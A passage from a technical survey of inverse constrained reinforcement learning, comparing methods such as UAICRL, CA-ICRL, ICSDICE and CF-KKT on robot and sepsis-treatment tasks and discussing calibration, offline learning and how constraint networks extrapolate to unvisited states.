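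Xu and Liu added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the transitions of the five robot tasks and trained each method with four seeds. The table gives the violation rate followed by the feasible reward.

| Task | UAICRL | VICRL | MECL | GACL | BC2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 7% / 1,714 | 57% / 615 | 67% / 343 | 29% / 577 | 69% / 333 |
| Blocked Ant | 42% / 1,314 | 37% / 642 | 52% / 965 | 29% / 388 | 31% / 595 |
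| Blocked Walker | 0% / 400 | 0% / 92 | 0% / 167 | 0% / 56 | 0% / 222 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 86% / 177 | 88% / 106 | 90% / 91 | 92% / 65 | 89% / 92 |
| Biased Pendulum | 52% / 0.26 | 91% / 0.14 | 93% / 0.14 | 87% / 0.06 | 91% / 0.16 |

UAICRL earned the most reward on every task, but it clearly reduced violations only on the half-cheetah and the pendulum. On the ant, three of the baselines had lower violation rates. In three grid worlds where 1% of actions were random, UAICRL violated the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of episodes, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best baseline in each.

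The risk levels may explain the robot results. The level $\alpha$ was 0.25 on the half-cheetah and pendulum but 0.95 on the other three tasks. By Xu and Liu's definition, a level of 0.95 leaves out only the best 5% of outcomes, so the limit is close to one on the ordinary average. For the episodes costing 1, 2 and 6, this level gives 3.1, compared with an average of 3. The higher rewards on the ant, walker and swimmer therefore probably come from other parts of the method.

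Xu and Liu set the budget to $10^{-8}$, so a limit on the average cost and a limit on CVaR both require almost zero cost. With non-negative costs, CVaR is at most $1/\alpha$ times the average, so at $\alpha = 0.25$ any policy with an average cost below $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ also meets the CVaR limit. The published algorithm adjusts the multiplier using the average cost, so it never enforces a CVaR limit directly, although CVaR still affects which actions the policy learns to avoid.

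A separate test trained the policy with the true constraint instead of an inferred one. In most cases, training with CVaR led to fewer violations than training with the average, but it sometimes made the policy too cautious to collect much reward. This supports using CVaR in policy training, though the loss of reward depends on the task.

A simulator's dynamics can also be wrong, which neither part of UAICRL covers. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, by Xu and Liu, represents this error as an opponent that interferes with the agent during training, so the policy learns to stay safe despite the interference.

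### Probabilities that something is forbidden

Other methods attach a probability to the constraint itself. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, first learn a penalty $w$ for each transition by comparing the features of the expert's behaviour with those of the current policy's. They then convert the penalty into a probability that the transition is forbidden:

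$$P(\text{forbidden}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ combines the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. A penalty of $3\sigma$ gives a probability of 88%.

This probability describes a belief about the rule, not how often a policy breaks it, so it is not a chance constraint. The belief is also not well founded, because a transition with no penalty still gets a 27% probability of being forbidden and the formula has no term for the number of demonstrations. The result is better seen as a penalty on a convenient scale. It worked well as a penalty in 9-by-9 grid worlds where 10% of actions failed at random, and false and missed constraints both became rarer as demonstrations increased. In a deterministic grid world with few demonstrations, counting transitions above 60% as forbidden produced fewer false constraints than Scobee and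 Sastry's search.

Constrained inverse optimal control turns a belief about the constraint into safe behaviour more directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) represent obstacles as boxes of unknown position and size. They keep every arrangement of boxes under which the demonstrations would be locally optimal. Often no path is safe under all of these arrangements, so they look for the path that best meets the task objective while being safe with at least a chosen probability. The robot replans as it learns more about the obstacles on the way.

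Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, replace the boxes with a Gaussian process over a constraint function $g$, which is at most zero where the robot may go. The method has four steps:

1. For each step of a demonstration, check whether the expert's path could be locally optimal there without the unknown constraint. If not, the expert must be touching the boundary, so $g = 0$.
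2. At these points, calculate the direction in which $g$ increases, and keep only the points where the data determine this direction uniquely.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the zeros and directions, with a penalty if it marks demonstrated states as unsafe.
4. Build a path piece by piece, adding a piece only if the whole path so far is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Step 4 uses the joint probability that all points on the path are safe, which depends on how strongly the safety of each point is correlated with that of the others. If each of ten points is safe with 99% probability, the whole path is safe with about 90% probability when the points are independent and 99% when they are perfectly correlated. VICRL's separate Beta distributions cannot represent these correlations.

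Given nine demonstrations of a car that had to stay below a certain elevation, the mean of the Gaussian process wrongly marked 1.7% of states as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. Adding a buffer of two standard deviations cut the share wrongly marked safe to 0.07% but raised the share wrongly marked unsafe to 65%, mostly far from the demonstrations. A neural network trained on the same boundary points wrongly marked 16% of states as safe. Chou and colleagues attribute its poor fit to the small number of points, about 100.

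The five planned paths shown for the car and the six for a quadrotor all satisfied the true constraint. Each was planned with a required safety probability of 90%, but eleven paths are too few to check that figure. The dynamics are known and deterministic, so the probability covers only uncertainty about the constraint. The method also requires demonstrations that are exactly locally optimal, which human demonstrations rarely are.

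*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses the same kind of probability to collect new demonstrations safely. It places each one's start and goal close to a suspected obstacle, but only where the Gaussian process gives at least a chosen probability of safety.

### Asking for a constraint at a chosen confidence level

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian et al.) presents CA-ICRL, a method that lets the user choose a confidence level $1-\delta$. The constraint it returns should be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. If the user chooses 90%, for example, a learned minimum gap between cars should be at least as large as the true minimum with 90% probability.

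Like VICRL, CA-ICRL uses a Beta distribution over feasibility, but for whole trajectories. It then scores each trajectory by a low quantile $\phi_\delta(\tau)$ instead of the mean:

$$\Pr\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi_\delta(\tau)\big) = 1-\delta .$$

Beta(8, 2) and Beta(4, 1) both have a mean of 0.8, so a method that uses the mean assigns both a cost of 0.2. Their 5% quantiles are about 0.57 and 0.47, so at 95% confidence the costs are 0.43 and 0.53. The trajectory with less evidence gets the higher cost.

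The evidence comes from comparing a trajectory $\tau$ with each of the $N$ demonstrations. For demonstration $i$, a transformer network outputs two numbers between 0 and 1. One, $u_i$, counts towards $\tau$ being feasible, and the other, $v_i$, counts against it. The parameters of the Beta distribution are in effect

$$a = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad b = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i .$$

Training follows the 2021 algorithm with $\phi_\delta$ in place of $\phi$, so each trajectory $\tau$ has constraint cost $1-\phi_\delta(\tau)$. The printed algorithm limits the average of $\phi_\delta$ instead, presumably by mistake. The quantile has no simple formula, so the method looks it up in a table and estimates its gradient by finite differences.

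More demonstrations loosen the constraint because they raise the highest possible score. The most favourable distribution that $N$ demonstrations can produce is Beta($N+1$, 1), whose $\delta$-quantile is $\delta^{1/(N+1)}$. At 95% confidence, the highest possible score is 0.47 with three demonstrations, 0.76 with ten, 0.97 with 100 and 0.99 with 300, so with very few demonstrations even an exact copy of the expert's trajectory looks risky.

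CA-ICRL uses this effect to indicate whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a target reward along with the confidence level. If the policy trained at that level falls short of the target, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again. This test can be misleading, because low reward may also result from poor policy training or from a target that the true constraint makes impossible, and more demonstrations would not fix either problem.

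### Results and whether the confidence level is accurate

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on noisy versions of the five robot tasks, with 50 runs per experiment. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% during training on every task except the pendulum. On most tasks, CA-ICRL also earned significantly more reward and had significantly fewer violations than the four baselines.

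They studied the effects of confidence and data mainly on the walker:

- At 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations.
- With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward.
- Raising the reward target from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed at 80% confidence.

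In a further test, using as many as 20,000 demonstrations instead of 300 improved results only slightly, which is consistent with the maximum score already being close to 1. The method also becomes slow with so much data because it compares every policy trajectory with every demonstration.

A low violation rate is useful in its own right but cannot confirm a confidence level, although Subramanian and colleagues take violation rates below 30% and 20% as evidence that the confidence levels of 70% and 80% hold. The confidence level refers to how often the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate measures how often a policy breaks the true constraint. If the true wall is at $-3$ and every run puts it at $-3.1$, the learned constraint is too loose in every run, yet the policies might cross the true wall in only 10% of episodes.

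The experiments also measured calibration on 500 trajectories per task, half of them feasible. This test groups trajectories by their predicted probability of being feasible and compares each group's average prediction with the share that are actually feasible. CA-ICRL had a smaller calibration error than VICRL on four tasks and a similar one on the pendulum. The test only covers labels for individual trajectories, so it doesn't show how often a whole constraint is strict enough either.

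The stated confidence level may not match the observed frequency, for two reasons. First, the likelihood depends on the Beta distribution only through $\phi_\delta$, so training can compensate for a change in $\delta$. Beta(4.3, 1) at 95% confidence and Beta(1.7, 1) at 70% both give a score of 0.5, and the data cannot distinguish them. Second, the guarantee applies to one trajectory at a time. If the scores of ten trajectories each independently have a 95% probability of being strict enough, the probability that all ten are is only 60%.

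One could check the confidence level directly by drawing new demonstrations for each run and counting the runs in which the learned constraint forbids everything the true one forbids. With 50 runs and a true frequency of 70%, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large discrepancy from the stated confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues do not report such a count, so the confidence level is best treated as a setting that makes the method more or less cautious.

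### Calibrating a threshold on held-out cases

Several robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces bounds that hold with a guaranteed probability. It gives each of $k$ held-out cases a score and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. A new case's score is then at or below the score in position $\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. According to *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), this requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ held-out cases, which is 9 for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

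*CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses the technique to set the safety margin of a neural control barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. The margin must be large enough to prevent violations without making the controller needlessly cautious. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on recorded failures in which a robot spilled a bottle, so that a backup controller takes over when another spill is likely.

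The usual ICRL data contain no violations. A learner could hold out 19 demonstrations, calculate their learned costs and use the highest as a limit, which a new demonstration would satisfy with a probability of at least 95%. This protects against a constraint that is too strict for the expert, but a constraint that allows everything would also pass. Calibrating how often a constraint is too loose requires examples of violations.

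The guarantee also requires the new case to come from the same source as the held-out ones. A policy that maximises reward under a learned constraint tends to go where that constraint is too loose, so its trajectories may differ from the expert's where violations are most likely.

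## Learning constraints from recorded data alone

Most ICRL methods lower feasibility scores only where the policy goes more often than the expert does. Without a simulator, the learner would therefore have to break a constraint in the real world to discover it.

In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) tested an intensive-care policy for treating sepsis that had learned without constraints. It chose a dose of a blood-pressure drug above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a level at which mortality rises, in 7.4% of its decisions, compared with 2.3% for physicians. It also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between two time points in 21% of its decisions, compared with 2.5% for physicians. An ordinary ICRL learner would have to give such treatments to patients to find out what physicians avoid.

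Offline ICRL works from a fixed set of recordings, such as hospital records or traffic data. The learner cannot run a new policy to see which states it visits, so the constraint update gets no new policy data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse RL* that, in the related problem of inferring rewards, an offline learner also has no control over which states and actions the data cover. Evidence about forbidden states has to come from recordings of someone who entered them, or from a model that predicts what would have happened.

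### ICSDICE: looking for behaviour that earns too much

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) uses recordings from both an expert who obeys a hard constraint and policies that may violate it. An optimal expert collects as much reward as the constraint allows, so any behaviour that would earn more must break the constraint somewhere. The paper's method, ICSDICE, searches the recordings for such behaviour.

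It describes behaviour by a distribution $d(s,a)$, the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The survey by Liu and colleagues sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate the distribution of the whole dataset, $d_O$, and the expert's average reward.
2. Find the superior distributions, which are those that some policy could produce and that earn more than the expert.
3. Give a positive cost to at least one pair in each superior distribution, choosing only pairs that the expert's data do not contain.

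For step 2, the method solves

$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \mu\, D_f(d \,\|\, d_O),$$

where $d$ may not include any pair that already has a cost. A further condition makes the visits to each state match the visits that lead into it, so that $d$ describes something a policy could do. $D_f$ measures how far $d$ is from the recorded data, and $\mu$ sets the weight of that difference.

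The learner has no samples from $d$, so it estimates the distribution-correction ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d_O(s,a)} .$$

Multiplying the reward at each recorded step by that step's ratio $w$ turns averages over the recordings into averages over the new behaviour, $\mathbb{E}_d[r] = \mathbb{E}_{d_O}[w\,r]$. This makes it possible to estimate the new behaviour's reward without carrying it out.

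In the earlier example with the lion, suppose the expert always takes the upper bridge, while other travellers in the recordings take the lower bridge or the long road. The table uses the KL divergence for $D_f$ and sets $\mu = 1$.

| Route | Reward | Share of recordings | Share in the best $d$ | Ratio $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bridge (expert) | 1 | 60% | 61% | 1.02 |
| Lower bridge (lion) | 2 | 10% | 28% | 2.77 |
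| Long road | 0 | 30% | 11% | 0.37 |

The new distribution earns 1.16 on average, more than the expert's 1, so it is superior. We cannot tell from its reward alone whether the lower bridge or the long road is forbidden. But always taking the lower bridge would also be superior, and the bridge is the only part of that behaviour that could be forbidden, so it must get a cost. Quan and colleagues also encourage sparse constraints, which favours leaving the long road open.

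When the weight $\mu$ is 10, the best distribution stays so close to the recordings that it earns only 0.84, and the search finds nothing to forbid. A small $\mu$ avoids this but leads to large ratios that depend on a few recorded steps. If nobody in the recordings waded across the river, wading has no ratio, so the method cannot determine whether it is forbidden.

Other research has found problems with these ratios that could affect a learned constraint. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that recent changes that improve the reward of offline policies also make the ratios unsuitable for estimating costs. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* notes that existing methods either assume the data cover everything relevant or add a regulariser that limits performance.

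### How well ICSDICE did

*Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reprints results from the ICSDICE paper for three robots. The half-cheetah has a limit on its position, the walker on its speed, and the ant on how fast its legs turn. Each entry gives the feasible reward, then the average cost.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant |
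|---|---|---|---|
| ICSDICE | 2,315 / 0.04 | 1,587 / 0.01 | 3,073 / 0.01 |
| ICSDICE with a general-purpose objective | 2,749 / 0.03 | 1,538 / 0.01 | 3,070 / 0.01 |
| SMODICE with the task reward added | 3,829 / 0.30 | 1,871 / 0.18 | 1,763 / 0.53 |
| Behaviour cloning | 731 / 0.30 | −7 / 0.01 | 876 / 0.04 |

SMODICE matches the expert's distribution without learning a constraint, and behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions. ICSDICE was tested in two versions, one with its own objective and one with the objective from OptiDICE, an existing offline method. Both kept costs low on all three robots, and the second did about as well as the first. SMODICE earned more reward on two of the robots, but at a much higher cost. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning a constraint rather than from how the ratio is estimated.

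ICSDICE requires no new constraint violations, but its recorded data must already include behaviour that broke the constraint and earned more reward than the expert.

### What an optimal path reveals about a wall

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, infers the constraint from expert data only. It borrows from constrained inverse optimal control the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every optimal path satisfies if the functions involved are smooth enough. In plain words:

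- The path obeys the constraint and the equations of motion.
- The constraint can push the path away from the forbidden side but never towards it.
- The constraint pushes only where the path touches the boundary.
- At every step, the pull of the reward and the push of the constraint balance, after allowing for the effect of each action on later steps.

Suppose a robot chooses where to stop on a line, with a reward of $-(x+5)^2$ and an unknown wall at $\theta$, so that $c = \theta - x \le 0$. The balance condition is

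$$2(x+5) - \lambda = 0 .$$

One demonstration can locate a wall exactly, but only if the wall affected where the expert stopped. If the expert stops at $x=-3$, then $\lambda = 4$. A positive $\lambda$ means the robot is touching the wall, so $\theta = -3$. If the expert stops at $-5$, where the reward is highest, then $\lambda = 0$, and the wall could be anywhere at or beyond $-5$.

When the constraint's form is known, Zhang and colleagues fit a neural network to the robot's dynamics and search for the threshold that best satisfies these conditions. The search is a mixed-integer program because at each step the expert either touches the constraint boundary or does not. They used one expert trajectory per robot. The swimmer and quadcopter had to avoid a round obstacle with a known centre, and the threshold was the obstacle's squared radius.

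| Robot | True threshold | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| Half-cheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

On the ant, both estimates are off by nearly 1, but the KKT estimate excludes safe ground and the ICSDICE estimate includes unsafe ground. Zhang and colleagues note that the ant's demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well than the others, which is consistent with a slightly suboptimal expert. In the example above, a suboptimal expert that stops at $-2.8$ would lead the method to put the wall there.

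### Imagining what the expert could have done

When the form of the constraint is unknown, the KKT conditions provide little information about places the expert never went. CF-KKT fills this gap with counterfactuals, which are predictions of what would have happened if the expert had acted differently:

1. Fit a dynamics model to the expert's transitions, and a value network $\hat V$ to the reward the expert collected after each state.
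2. Pick a stretch of 24 expert steps and make 64 altered copies of its actions by adding random noise.
3. Run the original actions and each altered copy through the model from the same starting state.
4. Add up the reward of each run, plus the estimated value of its final state.
5. Keep the altered runs that score higher than the original, and treat them as infeasible.
6. Train the constraint network to give each kept run an average cost above a margin, while applying a simplified version of the KKT conditions to the expert's own steps.

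With $H = 24$ steps, the score in step 4 is

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H).$$

The last term stops the method from keeping a run that gains a little immediate reward but ends in a bad position, such as a robot about to fall.

A lemma justifies step 5. Let $V^\star(s)$ be the most reward obtainable from $s$ in the time left without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if no permitted continuation exists. Suppose that the model is exact and that the expert's trajectory earns the most reward of any that obeys the constraint. Then any altered run that scores higher than the expert's, with $V^\star$ in place of $\hat V$, breaks the constraint in at least one of its $H$ steps.

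The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an altered run scores higher but none of its steps breaks the constraint. Its score is not minus infinity, so a permitted continuation exists. An agent that follows the altered actions and then the best such continuation obeys the constraint throughout and earns more than the expert did from the same state. This is impossible if the expert is optimal.

In the stopping example, the expert stops at $-3$ and earns $-4$. An altered action that stops at $-3.5$ would earn $-2.25$, so CF-KKT marks it as infeasible. Stopping at $-7.5$ is also forbidden but would earn only $-6.25$, so the method learns nothing from it directly. Like ICSDICE, CF-KKT finds forbidden behaviour only where it would have earned more than the expert's behaviour.

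### Results for CF-KKT

Zhang and colleagues first measured how well the learned unsafe regions overlapped the true ones in the four mazes described earlier. SMODICE had a mean IoU of 0.379, ICSDICE 0.425 and CF-KKT 0.707. CF-KKT gained most on the disk-shaped obstacle, with an IoU of 0.815 against 0.428. Robots that planned routes with the learned maps also spent less time in forbidden areas than robots that used ICSDICE's maps (4.2% of steps instead of 17.4% in one maze).

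Zhang and colleagues then ran tests on five robot tasks with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average number of steps that violated a constraint in each 1,000-step episode.

| Task | What the constraint limits | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | Angular velocity of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | Angle of the foot joint | 110.6 | 17.6 |
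| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker with speed limit | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every task. It earned more reward on BlockedAnt (2,449 against 2,265) and BlockedHopper, but less on the other three. It improved least on the half-cheetah, where actions affect position only after a delay. With 54 violating steps per episode, it is still far from enforcing a hard constraint.

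CF-KKT learned the constraint from expert data alone, but training these policies also used the 200,000 recorded steps from suboptimal policies, after removing steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. Someone with only safe recordings could still learn the constraint but would need another way to train the policy.

### Why the method needs both kinds of evidence

Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint with only the KKT terms and with only the counterfactuals, and measured the share of the suboptimal data that each learned constraint allowed.

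| Task | True share allowed | KKT only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| BlockedAnt | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| BlockedHopper | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker with speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The KKT terms alone are usually too permissive because they use only steps the expert took. Counterfactuals alone forbid everything because nothing in that version keeps costs low. Combining the two comes closest to the true share on average but is too strict on all five tasks.

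A network can mark the right share of states as forbidden but choose the wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden state has a higher learned cost than a randomly chosen permitted one, so guessing would score 0.5. The full method scored 0.99 on the half-cheetah but only 0.62 on BlockedAnt and 0.60 on BlockedHopper. The large drop in violations on those two tasks therefore doesn't show that the network located the boundary accurately. A strict constraint can also make a policy safer by leaving it little except expert-like steps to learn from.

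### When the expert, the model or the reward is wrong

If the expert is suboptimal, both methods can infer constraints that do not exist. Suppose the expert stops at $-2.8$ and earns $-4.84$. Stopping at $-2.9$ would earn $-4.41$ without violating any constraint, but CF-KKT would mark it as infeasible. The lemma still holds for runs that beat the expert by more than the reward the expert missed, so a safety margin in step 5 would help if that amount could be estimated. For ICSDICE, a suboptimal expert makes some permitted behaviour superior, and step 3 then assigns a cost to part of it. If the expert's data contain every pair in that behaviour, step 3 cannot be carried out.

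Errors in the dynamics model have a similar effect. CF-KKT runs the expert's actions through the same model, so errors common to both runs largely cancel, but errors that depend on the action remain. Suppose a robot runs at 5 metres per second because its motors can go no faster, but the model predicts 6 at full power. The faster run scores higher, so the method infers a speed limit that does not exist.

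The noise makes such errors more likely. On the robot tasks its standard deviation is 2, while motor commands must lie between −1 and 1, so over 60% of the altered commands end up at one of the limits. The model has learned only from the expert's actions, which may rarely include such commands. For constraints of known form, Zhang and colleagues prove that small changes in the model change the threshold at most proportionally, under conditions that rule out borderline cases. The proof does not cover the version with a constraint network.

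Their check against the true constraints is more reassuring, since between 92% and 100% of the kept runs, depending on the task, contained at least one real violation. However, they do not give the same figure for the runs that step 5 discarded. If violent random commands nearly always break a limit on joint velocity, comparing runs with the expert's reward may contribute less than these percentages suggest.

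The reward's slope must also be accurate, because the balance condition uses the direction in which reward increases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations on BlockedAnt rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps. Training the network to match the true slope as well reduced them to 67.0. But computing the true slope requires a formula for the reward, so this remedy is of little use when the reward is unknown.

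### Other sources of evidence

Fang and colleagues learn a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to generate treatment sequences that may be unsafe. Their transformer constraint network scores each decision using the patient's whole history, because the same dose can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another with the same current readings. With this constraint, a policy for treating sepsis stopped recommending excessive doses and sudden dose changes.

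It is harder to establish whether patients would do better. Fang and colleagues take equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, pick the half for whom the policy's dose was closest to the physician's, and count the survivors. The constrained policy scored 8.85% higher than the unconstrained one. But a policy could also score well by agreeing with physicians mainly on mild cases, in which patients tend to survive anyway.

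Many constraints fit the same recordings. Zhao and colleagues address this with ExICL, which uses expert and non-expert data to train a diffusion model, a model that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. To test a candidate constraint, ExICL steers generation towards high reward and low cost and checks whether the result matches the expert's behaviour. It doesn't have to train a new policy for each candidate, so it can collect several constraints that fit and let a person choose. On the half-cheetah, ExICL earned a feasible reward of 5,298, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. The two methods earned about the same on the ant. ExICL still relies on non-expert recordings.

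Another option is to have people point out bad behaviour. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses whole trajectories that someone has labelled as undesirable to learn which steps are risky. Its median safety score was 3.7 times better than the best earlier method's. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains a policy to match the expert's distribution and stay away from that of the bad examples. It proves that the training problem is convex, and so easier to solve reliably, if the expert data outweigh the bad data. Neither approach has to infer a prohibition from reward the expert passed up, so a careless expert or an inaccurate reward does less damage, but somebody has to record and label the violations.

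## What the constraint network says about states the expert never visited

A constraint update uses only states that the expert or a training policy has visited, plus, in CF-KKT, synthetic counterfactual trajectories close to the expert's. The network also scores every other state, but those scores are untested extrapolations. This matters when a new reward, a new robot or a longer training run leads a policy to those states.

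Extrapolated scores can be wrong in either direction. If a forbidden state scores near 1, a policy will visit it when doing so earns reward. If a safe state scores near 0, the policy loses useful options, such as the only route to a new goal.

### How networks extrapolate

A network with ReLU units divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear function in each. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the network has no data from which to form new regions beyond the edge of the training set, so the outermost linear piece, or a constant, continues indefinitely. If a constraint network ends in a sigmoid, a score that is rising or falling at the edge of the data can therefore approach 1 or 0 beyond it, in which case the output is most extreme where there is no evidence.

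Networks with many inputs may behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

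For a plain classifier trained on equal amounts of expert and policy data, that constant is 0.5, which is too low to satisfy any small budget. For the 2021 algorithm it is close to 1, because only the regulariser affects a constant score. The classifier would therefore tend to mark unfamiliar states as forbidden, while the 2021 algorithm would tend to mark them as allowed. This is only a prediction, since Kang and colleagues did not study constraint networks or robots.

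### Going round a learned wall

Suppose a robot must not go left of $x=-3$, whatever its second coordinate $y$. It trains in a narrow corridor, so $y=0$ in all the demonstrations and in all the training policies' trajectories. A very simple constraint network fits these data well with

$$\phi(x,y) = \sigma\big(4(x+3) + w\,y\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gradient for the weight $w$ is proportional to $y$, which is always zero, so $w$ keeps the random value it started with. The table uses $w=1$.

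| Position $(x, y)$ | True rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Allowed | 1.00 |
| (−5, 0) | Forbidden | 0.00 |
| (−5, 16) | Forbidden | 1.00 |
| (0, −16) | Allowed | 0.02 |

The learned wall is a slanted line that crosses the corridor in the right place. If the robot later works in an open hall where it earns more reward further left, it can drive to $y=16$ and cross the true wall there at almost no learned cost. It will also avoid safe ground around $(0,-16)$.

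Training in the hall would probably have closed the gap. A policy that found the way around would have produced data with $y=16$, and the next constraint update would have lowered the scores there, much as the boundary moved in the earlier halving example. The low score at $(0,-16)$ is harder to correct because it keeps policies away from that area, so no data from there ever raise it.

A penalty on large weights would shrink $w$ to zero and make the wall run straight across the hall. That is correct here, but it would be too strict if the real obstacle were a narrow pillar, and demonstrations along one line cannot distinguish the two cases.

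### What experiments have shown

The hall example rests only on reasoning about the mechanism. The closest experimental evidence that a planner exploits errors in a learned map comes from the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, where a shortest-path planner used the learned maps. In the maze with the disk, the planner never entered the forbidden area when it had the true map. With ICSDICE's map, it spent 14% of its steps there and earned slightly more reward. In another maze, ICSDICE's map raised the share of violating steps from 1.8% to 17.4% and improved the return from −58.2 to −45.8. The planner gained reward by cutting through ground that the map wrongly marked as free. However, ICSDICE also learns from recordings that may enter forbidden areas, so some of these errors may be in places where it had data.

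Research on learned rewards isolates the cause better. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used a small two-room world where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The training policies rarely visited the outer room, and the reward network sometimes gave states there spuriously high rewards. Some new agents that trained on the finished reward earned almost no true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward closely matched the true one on the training data but would have led an agent in a new environment to an object that destroys the goal.

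A plot in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* shows over-restriction. The expert's 150 trajectories were concentrated around a circular obstacle. The learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but it also marked the region further out, which contained no obstacles.

The same algorithm can constrain the agent too little or too much, depending on its settings. When Papadopoulos and Vouros ran the 2021 algorithm on their goal task, one group of settings gave a reward of 23.2 and a cost of 62.6, almost the same as PPO with no constraint (23.6 and 61.0). Another group gave a reward of −0.5 and a cost of 42.8. They did not map the learned scores, so it is unclear whether unvisited states caused these results.

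### The 2021 test on new robots

Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints from the ant to two new robots, an ant with two legs disabled and a point robot. The point robot earns reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10, which the ant's wall at $x=-3$ cuts across. Position is the only part of its state that it shares with the ant, so for this test they retrained the constraint networks on the ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. They then trained each new robot under the fixed constraint, with five seeds.

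Only the constraint from the paper's own method led to expert-level performance. The constraints from the plain classifier and the adversarial baseline prevented all violations but left the robots with less reward than a robot that ignored the wall. Even that robot earned very little, because it soon hit the wall and episodes ended at the first violation.

The failure may be due to extrapolation, but it may also be due to how Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints. For the new robots, they used every network as a cost with a multiplier and a small budget, including the adversarial network, which had been part of the reward on the original ant. Once an adversarial network can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert, it scores every step at about 0.5. That score does little harm in a reward, but as a cost it exceeds the budget under any policy, so the multiplier keeps growing.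 The experiment therefore shows that a constraint can work on one robot and fail on another, but not that unvisited states caused the failure.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

When there is only one task, the constraint game of Kim and colleagues tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, as maximum likelihood does in the earlier discussion. This happens because an entropy bonus gives the learner some chance of visiting every reachable state.

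Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same dynamics and constraint but have different rewards. An expert fetching a plate and an expert washing one take different routes through a kitchen, and each route shows that some ground is safe. With $K$ tasks, the game becomes

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(J_{r_k}(\pi_E^k)-J_{r_k}(\pi^k)+\lambda^k\big[J_c(\pi^k)-J_c(\pi_E^k)\big]\Big).$$

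Each task $k$ has its own reward $r_k$, expert $\pi_E^k$, policy $\pi^k$ and multiplier $\lambda^k$, but there is only one cost $c$. The algorithm works as follows:

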